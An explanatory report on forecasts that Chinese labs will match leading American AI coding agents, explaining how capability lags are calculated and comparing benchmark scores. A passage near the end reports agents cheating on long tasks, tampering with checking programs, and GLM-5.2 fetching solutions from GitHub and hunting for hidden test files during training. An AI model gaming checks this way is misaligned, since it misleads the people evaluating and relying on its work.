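# When Chinese AI labs will match today's best software agents, and how much algorithmic efficiency helps

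## The forecast that Chinese labs will catch up within six to twelve months

In 2026, several well-known people in American technology and politics estimated that China's AI companies were roughly six to twelve months behind the best American ones. Their estimates were about large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code. Writing and running software has become the most valued use of these models, so the claim that China is about to catch up is largely about how well Chinese models can program.

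"The frontier" means the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Three American companies are at or near it: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The Chinese labs that matter most here are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM; the company is called Zhipu in China), DeepSeek, and Alibaba (Qwen). Some are small. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI who works on Chinese AI, estimates that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

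### What the labs build

A software agent is a model that works through a programming task by itself. Suppose a website keeps logging users out at random. A chatbot would suggest code for a person to try. An agent opens the project's files, runs the program to reproduce the fault, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The model produces only text, so an ordinary program executes the commands in that text and feeds the results back to the model.

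Labs train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and learns to predict each next one. Post-training then turns this general predictor into a model that can do useful tasks. An important part of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can mark each attempt by running the code.

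Qian cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. This shift matters for any forecast about China because post-training needs specialised data, and China's suppliers of that data are at a very early stage. For pre-training, as Qian points out, Chinese and American labs draw on largely the same, mostly Western, internet.

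What training changes is the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, or trillions. Many current models use only a part of these for each token, so developers quote two sizes, total parameters and active parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

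C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip performs only so many operations a second. A lab with fewer or slower chips has to train for longer, train a smaller model on less text, or find a method that reaches the same result with fewer operations.

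Most leading Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run the model without going through the company. Once people have copies, nobody can withdraw the model. The American models in these forecasts are closed, so access to them can be cut off. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称中国AI明年一季度达到Fable级别* (2026), a report from a Chinese news portal, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On 13 June the US Commerce Department barred the company from supplying it to non-Americans, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. Four days later Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows free commercial use.

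### The releases of 2026

The forecasts begin with Claude Mythos Preview. In its system card, the technical and safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic (2026) called Mythos Preview its "most capable frontier model to date" and reported much higher test scores than for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The model was also unusually good at finding security holes in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of partners. Fable 5, released two months later, was the first Mythos-class model available to the general public.

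Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 later impressed Silicon Valley because it could match the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8, although Opus models rank below the Mythos class. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, then came as a shock because its performance approached that of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, The Next Web reported that month. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

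| Date in 2026 | Model | Lab | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected partners only |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Public, then offline after the order of 13 June |
| 17 June (Beijing time) | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight |
| By late July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight |
| Between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Successor to GLM-5.2 |
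| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Public |

### Who forecast what

In April, within days of the Mythos announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Financial Times he suspected that open-source models and Chinese developers would be able to replicate Mythos's capabilities in six to twelve months. This is the newspaper's paraphrase, not a direct quotation. Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*, a Spanish translation of the interview, and an English summary by Lapshin and Kotova both give it in the same form. Counted from mid-April, the forecast covers mid-October 2026 to mid-April 2027.

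Amodei used the same figure on 5 May, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*, quotes him as saying that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" and that he "would guess" other AI labs were one to three months behind. Amodei then treated the Chinese labs' current gap as a deadline. According to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*, he said that it left "roughly that amount of time" to fix the tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. But a lab that is six months behind today will match today's best model in six months only if the gap stays constant.

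A user of the social network X asked Elon Musk, whose own companies also develop AI models, when he expected China to reach Fable level, adding that GLM-5.2 had surely shortened the gap. Musk replied on 18 June, "Probably Q1", meaning the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie of Z.ai answered the same evening that it "won't take that long", in the English wording of Morales (2026), in *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have*. (Morales calls Tang the company's CEO, while the Chinese report calls him its chief scientist.) Tang named no date. Both Morales and Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, took him to mean before the end of the year. That is the natural reading of his reply, but a one-line post from a man with a competing product is weak evidence for a forecast.

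David Sacks, until recently the White House's "AI czar", said on the Fox Business programme "Kudlow" on 8 June, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China" (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was arguing that overregulation could make America lose its lead, and he did not name a model or a date by which China would catch up. A month earlier he had made a narrower prediction that Chinese models, among others, would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*).

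PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?* collected several similar estimates from the preceding months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models were six months behind. Sacks had said three to six months in June 2025, so his estimate of the American lead grew over a year in which many commentators said China was catching up. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave the widest range and the clearest definition. He said a Chinese company matches the best new American model roughly six to 18 months after its release.

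### Different targets and different clocks

These statements are about different things, so they are not several estimates of one number. Amodei made his April forecast about Mythos Preview in a conversation about cybersecurity. A Chinese model that found software vulnerabilities as well as Mythos Preview would arguably fulfil it, even if the model were worse at building a large program from scratch. Musk and Tang were talking about "Fable level", which nobody in the exchange defined. Sacks was talking about two countries. None of them singled out software agents, so anyone testing the forecasts on programming tasks has to choose the tests.

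Amodei was also measuring from his own company's model, which he believed was ahead of everyone else's. If other American labs were one to three months behind Anthropic, and Chinese labs were six to twelve months behind Anthropic, then Chinese labs were three to eleven months behind the other American labs. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months falls inside both ranges. The two men's statements are therefore consistent both with complete agreement about the state of Chinese AI and with a difference of half a year.

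The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Musk's first quarter of 2027 is about seven to ten months after the release of Fable 5. But Fable 5 belongs to the same class as Mythos Preview, and the same quarter is about nine to twelve months after that model was announced on 7 April. Musk's forecast therefore falls in the later half of Amodei's range, even though it sounds more optimistic about China than Amodei's upper figure. Counting from the day a model is ready, rather than the day customers can use it, would make the lag longer still. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months.

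Sacks made his remark on 8 June, about a day before Fable 5 came out. Mythos Preview existed by then but the public could not use it, so whether the American frontier included a Mythos-class model that day depends on whether restricted models count. A comparison of public models would also leave out any that Chinese labs are keeping private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good".

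Release dates also matter because labs need to be able to query a stronger model to distil it, which means training their own model on its outputs. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3. Amodei wrote that month that distillation could bring China to "within a few months of the US frontier" but not past it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*. If distillation is a large part of how Chinese labs keep up, the time they take to match a Mythos-class model should be counted from closer to June, when Fable 5 opened to the public, than to April.

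Even if these forecasts come true, the race won't necessarily be over, and the gap between the two countries may not have shrunk at all. The forecasts are about matching Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and Anthropic has released newer models since. A Chinese lab that matched Fable 5 in January 2027, inside Musk's window, would be matching a model from the previous June at a time when Fable 5.2 was already two months old.

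### Why the length of the lag matters

The lag became a policy question in its own right in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He argued, in a passage that Qian quotes, that if democracies slow down on their own by more than the American lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". His own figures leave little room, because he put the lead at six to twelve months in the spring, and in the essay he describes the good that "an extra year or two" could do. Qian replies that nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown, but none had a clear answer, and the one implicit in American policy seemed to be "the larger, the better".

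## How a lag in months is calculated

The forecasts of 2026 are in months. Researchers calculate a lag in months indirectly, from test scores and release dates, using a rule that converts a difference in scores into a length of time. Two reasonable rules can give different lags from the same scores, such as five months and eleven months.

People disagree partly because they mean different lags. The blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward lag is how long ago the frontier was at the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward lag is the time from a frontier model's release until the first Chinese model matches it. Most published figures are backward lags, which anyone with the scores can calculate today. The forward lag is a forecast until the match happens, and Amodei and Musk were talking about this lag when they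 named a date.

### One scale for models and tests

Calculating both lags requires a score that stays comparable over several years. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) rarely provides one, because early models all score near 0% and later ones near 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

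Every model gets a capability C, which is its ECI score. Every benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. (C and D meant compute and tokens in the formula for training; here they have nothing to do with either.) The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. If the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. Ho and colleagues chose this curve because they assumed that scores rise roughly linearly with capability when the benchmark's difficulty suits the model, and flatten out when the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy.

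The slope determines how wide that useful range is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model at ECI 140 should score 39% on it and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. A model needs about 2.8/α more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%, which is 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models near that difficulty, but much worse at separating models far from it.

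A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that have no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in the index over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption in the method.

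The fit does not determine the scale, because adding ten points to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would not change any prediction. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model has a 90% interval for its position relative to those two. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a difference of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

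The assumption that one number can describe a model is the main weakness here for a question about software agents. Ho and colleagues found that their curve underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and overpredicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Two models with equal ECI scores can therefore differ in how well they program. Epoch AI also publishes a software-engineering version of the index, but it can't be used to time a catch-up over several years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the software-engineering index can't show whether coding has improved faster than other skills.

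### From points to months

The most direct way to calculate the lag is to pick a threshold and count the months between the first group reaching it and the second group reaching it. Analysts usually compare closed models with open-weight ones, but the method works equally well for American and Chinese models. The table applies the method to the ECI scores that Epoch AI used in a September 2026 analysis.

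| ECI threshold | First American model to reach it | First Chinese model to reach it | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | o1-mini and o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| 140 | o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version), 28 May 2025 | 5.3 |
| 145 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | 6.7 |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
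| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | Still open |

These figures are fragile because a small change in the threshold can change the gap by more than a month. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 144.99 in September 2025, just short of the 145 threshold, and counting it as a pass would cut that gap from 6.7 months to 5.5. Raising the 150 threshold by half a point would make Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, the first American model to pass, and would cut the gap to GLM-5.1 from 8.0 months to 4.6.

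Analysts therefore need a rule for when a slightly lower score counts as catching up. When Epoch AI compares the two countries, it treats models within one point of each other as equal. When it compares open and closed models, it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is statistically significantly better. The average lag between open and closed models is four months under this rule, and would be six if the open model had to score strictly higher.

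Using the follower's own score as the threshold avoids an arbitrary choice. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag as the time from when a proprietary model first reached that score to the follower's release. On a different index, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 by this method.

That rule tends to give too short a lag, because the proprietary model it finds is usually somewhat better than the follower. Bracketing deals with this by measuring the time back to two frontier models, the one scoring just below the follower and the one scoring just above it. The weaker model gives an overestimate of the lag and the stronger one an underestimate. Interpolating between the two scores gives a central figure.

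Brackets and thresholds both depend heavily on the measurement date. The lag grows by a day every day between Chinese releases, then drops when a new model comes out. By Epoch AI's one-point rule and the scores in the table's source, China was 7.1 months behind on 15 July 2026. The next day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. The lag in a headline will therefore nearly always be shorter in the week of a big Chinese release than in the week before.

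Trend lines smooth out the jumps between individual releases. The analyst plots scores against release date, then fits one line through successive frontier models and another through the best Chinese models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it favours neither side and shows whether the gap is growing, but also notes that a fitted line can hide a real change of pace, and so could be unfair to a Chinese model that had just broken the trend.

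### The straight-line case

If both trends are straight, the arithmetic is short. Let the frontier now stand at F and rise by b points a year. The follower is G points lower and rises by d points a year. At time t, counted in years from today,

frontier = F + b × t

follower = F − G + d × t

For the backward lag, we need the time x in the past at which the frontier had the follower's present score. Setting F − b × x equal to F − G gives

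backward lag = G / b

For the remaining wait, we need the time y in the future at which the follower reaches today's frontier score. Setting F − G + d × y equal to F gives

remaining wait = G / d

The backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader improved, while the forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower is improving, because the target stays fixed at the leader's current level.

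If the frontier model came out today, the remaining wait is also its forward lag. If it came out some time ago, the time already gone has to be added:

forward lag = time since the target's release + (target's score − follower's score) / d

Suppose the gap is 7 points, the frontier gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10. The backward lag is 7/14 of a year, or 6 months, and the wait is 7/10 of a year, or 8.4 months. The two figures are equal only if the frontier and the follower gain points at the same rate, which keeps the gap constant, as Amodei assumed for his deadline. The wait is longer here because the follower gains more slowly, and it would be shorter than the backward lag if the follower gained faster than the frontier.

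### When the frontier speeds up or jumps

Epoch AI finds that the frontier gained about 6 points a year until September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and among them the frontier has gained about 14 points a year.

Dividing the gap by the current slope gives the wrong lag when the lag extends back past such a change. For example, a 7-point gap three months after the change could consist of 3.5 points that the frontier gained in three months at the new pace and 3.5 points that it gained in the previous seven months at the old one. The backward lag is then ten months, but G/b with the new slope gives six.

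Forecasts can also err in the other direction, by overestimating the wait. A follower that repeats everything the frontier did exactly six months later might be 3 points behind before the frontier accelerates and 7 points behind six months afterwards, although its backward lag has been six months throughout. An analyst who projects the follower's old pace of 6 points a year will predict that it needs 14 months to reach the frontier's current level. It will need only six, because it is about to speed up too. So a widening gap in points is weak evidence of a widening gap in time, at least soon after the frontier accelerates.

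When a new frontier model jumps 5 points above the previous best, the follower still matches the same older model, so its bracket doesn't move. But its wait to match the best model grows by 5/d, which is six months at 10 points a year. Mythos Preview had this effect in April 2026. scaling01 notes that it doesn't change Kimi K3's bracket, because Kimi K3 scores far below it. A jump does change fitted lines. For example, scaling01's line for Anthropic rises by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and by 18.1 without it.

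### Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview

Shortly after Kimi K3 was announced on 16 July 2026, scaling01 published an analysis that uses both brackets and trend lines on the same data. Both of its main inputs were estimates. Epoch AI had run only some of its tests on Kimi K3, so scaling01 combined those results with Moonshot's own and calculated an ECI of 155.53 (90% interval 153.87 to 158.21). Mythos Preview had no general ECI score, so scaling01 converted the score Anthropic had published on its own variant of the index, which gave 161 (90% interval 158 to 166). That figure is plausible because Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview, stood at 160 at the time.

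| What scaling01 calculated | Central result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Backward lag, from a bracket | 5.3 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward lag, from national trend lines | 6.1 months | |
| Forward lag to Mythos Preview, on China's national trend | 11 months (7 March 2027) | 8.7 to 14.4 months |
| The same, on Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 months (23 December 2026) | 7.1 to 10.6 months |
| The same, on Z.ai's own trend | 8.8 months (31 December 2026) | 6.6 to 12.5 months |

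The bracket runs from GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, to GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3's score was much closer to GPT-5.3-Codex's, so the interpolated lag is almost at the top of the range. The ranges for the forward lags are 90% intervals.

The same data give lags of both 5 and 11 months because the two figures cover different intervals. The 5 months run from GPT-5.3-Codex to Kimi K3, which roughly matched it. The 11 months run from Mythos Preview, which Kimi K3 had not matched, to a Chinese model that did not yet exist. By 16 July, 3.3 months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 was still 5.47 points short of it. On the national trend, a Chinese model would close that gap in another 7.7 months, which implies a gain of about 8.5 points a year from Kimi K3's score. Adding 3.3 and 7.7 gives 11 months.

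Pace accounts for about half of the difference. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, gaining the 5.47 points would have taken 4.7 months, and the forward lag would have been 8 months. Much of the rest comes from the jump, because Mythos Preview was well above the frontier's trend when it was announced. Epoch AI's later trend line puts the frontier at about 159.6 that week, even though the later scores are generally a little higher than July's.

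Moonshot's own fitted line rises by 13.8 points a year. At that rate, gaining 5.47 points from Kimi K3's actual score takes 4.8 months, which gives a forward lag of 8.0 months. scaling01's figure is 8.6 months because the fitted line passes about 0.6 points below Kimi K3's score.

The national date and the Moonshot date can't both be right, because if Moonshot matches Mythos Preview in December, so has China. Which date to prefer depends on how long a fast-improving lab can keep up its pace. A single lab's trend line rests on fewer releases, and an analyst who picks the steepest lines is partly selecting for luck, an effect scaling01 mentions when discussing why Moonshot and Z.ai have risen so fast. But the leading lab sets the national record, so a slow national projection will be wrong if even one lab stays on a faster line. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* reports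 that Kimi K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. If so, the score was no reason in July to abandon the slower projection.

Anyone updating the calculation has to use scores from the same version of the index. Epoch AI refits them all together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. In the September data, Kimi K3 is at 157.33, almost two points above scaling01's estimate. Fable 5 also rose, from 160 to 162.48, and the gap between the two models grew slightly. Subtracting the new Kimi K3 score from the old target of 161 would shorten the estimated wait by about two months, even though Kimi K3 has not gained on Fable 5.

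### Gaps that are still open

Averaging how long past gaps took to close underestimates the forward lag. The average leaves out gaps that are still open, and the gaps that take longest to close are the most likely to be open when the average is taken.

The thresholds in the earlier table show the size of the error. By the end of March 2026, Chinese models had reached three of them, after 4.3, 5.3 and 6.7 months, for an average of 5.4. That average left out two gaps that were still open, at 7.8 months for the 150 threshold and 3.6 months for the 155 threshold. Those gaps closed after 8.0 and 7.1 months, which raised the average for all five to 6.3. The March figure was therefore almost a month too low, and this could have been suspected at the time because the gap at 150 was already longer than any of the closed ones.

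A better calculation includes gaps that have not yet closed and treats the age of each as its minimum length. Medical researchers do the same in survival studies for patients who are still alive when the study ends. Some published averages leave these gaps out because they cover only levels that both groups have reached. Epoch AI measured the distance between open and closed models "across the range of ECI values where such lines can be drawn", which excludes everything above the best open model. Such an average describes past gaps fairly, but anyone who uses it to predict the next match will expect that match too soon.

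The backward lag of one model on one day doesn't have this problem, because all the releases it compares the model with have already happened.

### How uncertain scores become uncertain dates

To convert an error in a score to an error in time, we divide it by the rate of improvement, so a slower rate gives a larger error in time. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is 4.3 points wide. That corresponds to 3.7 months of backward lag at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, and about six months of waiting at the 8.5 points a year that the national projection implies.

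The slope, the frontier's yearly gain, is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.55 units on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A gap of 6 months at the central estimate could be anywhere from 4.9 to 7.3 months across that interval, even if every score were exact.

scaling01's range for the national forecast, 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, covers the uncertainty of the Chinese trend line but holds the target at exactly 161. The target was the shakier number. If Mythos Preview really belonged at 158, Kimi K3 was only 2.5 points short of it, and the forward lag at 8.5 points a year comes to 6.8 months. If it belonged at 166, the forward lag is 18 months. The two ends of the interval would put the match almost a year apart. Some of this uncertainty may cancel out, because both scores depend on the same two fixed models and the same estimates of benchmark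 difficulty, so an error in those can push both in the same direction. An analyst can allow for this by refitting the index many times on resampled data and comparing the two models within each refit, as Epoch AI does for open and closed models.

Even an exact trend line would not give the release date of the first model to reach 161, because labs release models every few months and their scores fall above or below the line. Epoch AI's frontier forecast includes both this scatter and the uncertainty in the line. Its 90% range for a new frontier model in mid-July 2026 is 160.2 to 168.6, a spread equal to about seven months of progress. Chinese progress is also uneven. Kimi K3 alone raised the Chinese record by 3.8 points, which is more than five months of progress at 8.5 points a year.

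## What tests of software agents show

By the summer of 2026, the best Chinese models were about as good as the best American ones on short programming tasks, but in June and July they were still well behind Anthropic's models on harder and longer tasks. The strongest evidence that they have since caught up comes from a single test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro drew level in October.

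### Fixing existing software

In the SWE-bench tests, an agent gets a copy of a real software project and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It edits the code, and a grading program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The older version, SWE-bench Verified, no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. Of its 500 tasks, 455 would take a person less than an hour. Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the tasks under 15 minutes and 95% of those between 15 minutes and an hour. Claude Opus 5 solved 98% and 97% of the same groups.

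SWE-bench Pro is harder. Its designers took 1,865 problems from 41 active projects and kept some of those projects private, according to *SWE-Bench Pro*. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists scores of 62.1% for GLM-5.2, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5, released earlier in the same month as GLM-5.2, leads LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* table with 80.0%.

Developers reported all 32 scores in that table themselves, and settings differ between companies. Z.ai, for example, wrote a tailored instruction for its run. An independent rerun of 151 tasks, CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026), produced much lower scores. The best setup, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex, solved only 37.7% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Those 151 tasks may be harder than average, but the lower scores are still a reason to be cautious about the 7-point gap between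 GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. Differences in settings are less likely to explain GLM-5.2's 18-point gap to Fable 5.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. The agent gets a written task and a command line in an isolated environment, and must produce a working result, such as a database, a trained model or a compiled program. A separate program then checks the result. Version 2.1, from May 2026, has 89 tasks. Version 4.0, from August, has 66 harder tasks and allows eight hours for each.

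On version 2.1, Chinese models looked as good as American ones. Z.ai reports 81.0% for GLM-5.2 and 85% for Opus 4.8 in the same harness (the program that runs the model's commands). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* also cites a gap of about four points from Vals AI. GLM-5.2 led 82.7% to 78.9% when each model used its best reported harness, although Z.ai had removed the time limit for its own run. Handyai's *Model Drop* reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3% at its launch, above Fable 5's 84.6%.

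The results were very different on harder tasks. In July the Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0, with 74 new tasks, and ran both models in the same harness. GLM-5.2 solved 5.1% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 21.1%.

Part of the widening is a ceiling effect, since models that all score around 80% have little room to differ. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also grew, from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on version 3.0. But the ceiling can't explain all of the change, because Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 on version 2.1 by about as much as Fable 5 led Opus 4.8. On the new tasks, Opus 4.8 solved four times as many as GLM-5.2, while Fable 5 solved only 1.6 times as many as Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 would show this pattern if it had been trained on tasks that resemble the published ones, or if it were weaker on harder work.

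The Terminal-Bench team changed the tasks and time limits again for version 4.0, so the table below includes only scores from that version. The scores for the American and GLM models come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard. The score for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from an independent run, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Tasks solved, version 4.0 |
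|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 23.6% ± 3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 44.5% ± 3.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | about 13% |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 41.8% ± 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 57.9% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 64.8% ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 67.2% |

Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 on version 2.1, but on this test it scored about 13%, solving fewer than a third as many tasks as Fable 5. Just over three months later, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved about two thirds of the tasks, level with Opus 5.5. The forward lag on this test was about two months from Fable 5 to GLM-5.3, if we count scores within the margin of error as equal, and one month from Opus 5.5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both lags are far shorter than the six to twelve months in the forecasts.

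Kimi K3.1 Pro also had the highest score in Artificial Analysis's own run, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Fable 5.2 is not in the top three, either because it scored lower or because Artificial Analysis had not run it yet.

This is strong evidence that Chinese labs have caught up on this kind of task, but it comes from only one test. Each task is worth 1.5 points, so Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 differ by less than two tasks, and different organisations measured their scores. The margins in the table cover only random variation between runs on the same 66 tasks. Most of the tasks had been public since July, so any lab releasing a model in October had time to train on similar ones. Artificial Analysis has begun to run version 4.1, which keeps the tasks but updates the checking programs. The Terminal-Bench team makes such updates to relax checks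 that were too strict or to close loopholes, so the order at the top could still change.

### Projects that take many hours

Two other tests give agents much larger jobs. The company Proximal built FrontierSWE from open-ended technical projects such as optimising a compiler or training a model to predict protein structures. When the first version came out, agents spent an average of 11 hours on each task and failed almost every one, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*.

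*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on 20 tasks, each with a solution written by a person and several layers of automatic checks. The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. Agents often failed because they checked their own work badly, declared the task impossible or stopped too early.

Z.ai published results from both tests in June but did not run them itself. Proximal ran FrontierSWE, and Abundant AI ran its own test, SWE-Marathon.

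| Model | FrontierSWE ("dominance" score) | SWE-Marathon (solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.1 | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.4 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.6 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.6 | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 1% |

GLM-5.2 was less than a point behind Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE but solved only half as many tasks on SWE-Marathon. Both tests rank all five models in the same order, so their results differ only in the size of the gap. One likely reason is that FrontierSWE's dominance score probably measures how an agent's partial results compare with those of other agents, while SWE-Marathon counts only finished work. A dominance score of 75 can't mean that the agent completed 75% of the projects, because agents completed almost none when FrontierSWE came out.

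Counting only finished work magnifies small differences between agents when a project is long. If a project has 100 steps and every one has to go right, an agent that gets each step right 98.0% of the time will finish 13% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 98.7% of the time will finish 27%. This arithmetic is too simple, because real agents can repair mistakes, but it shows how one model can complete twice as many projects as another that is nearly as reliable at each step. The twofold difference is what matters to a customer who needs the finished program.

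The SWE-Marathon figures come from a small sample. Desai, one of the benchmark's authors, mentions 100 attempts with GLM-5.2, or five per task, so its 13% score means 13 successes. The whole gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could come from three tasks that Opus 4.8 always solved and GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.2 was also level with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, so when it came out it trailed Anthropic on long projects, but not American labs in general.

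Long tasks also give agents more chances to cheat, for instance by tampering with the checking program. *SWE-Marathon* reports cheating in 13.8% of attempts across all models. Desai found it in only 3% of GLM-5.2's attempts, so cheating is unlikely to have inflated its score. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, GLM-5.2 downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched for hidden test files during training until Z.ai built a filter to block this.

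Proximal replaced its test in September. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* says the new version has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Agents get up to 20 hours per task, and all models run in the same harness. The main score is now the average of five runs, each marked from 0 to 100%, so it can't be compared with the dominance scores from June.

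### METR's time horizons

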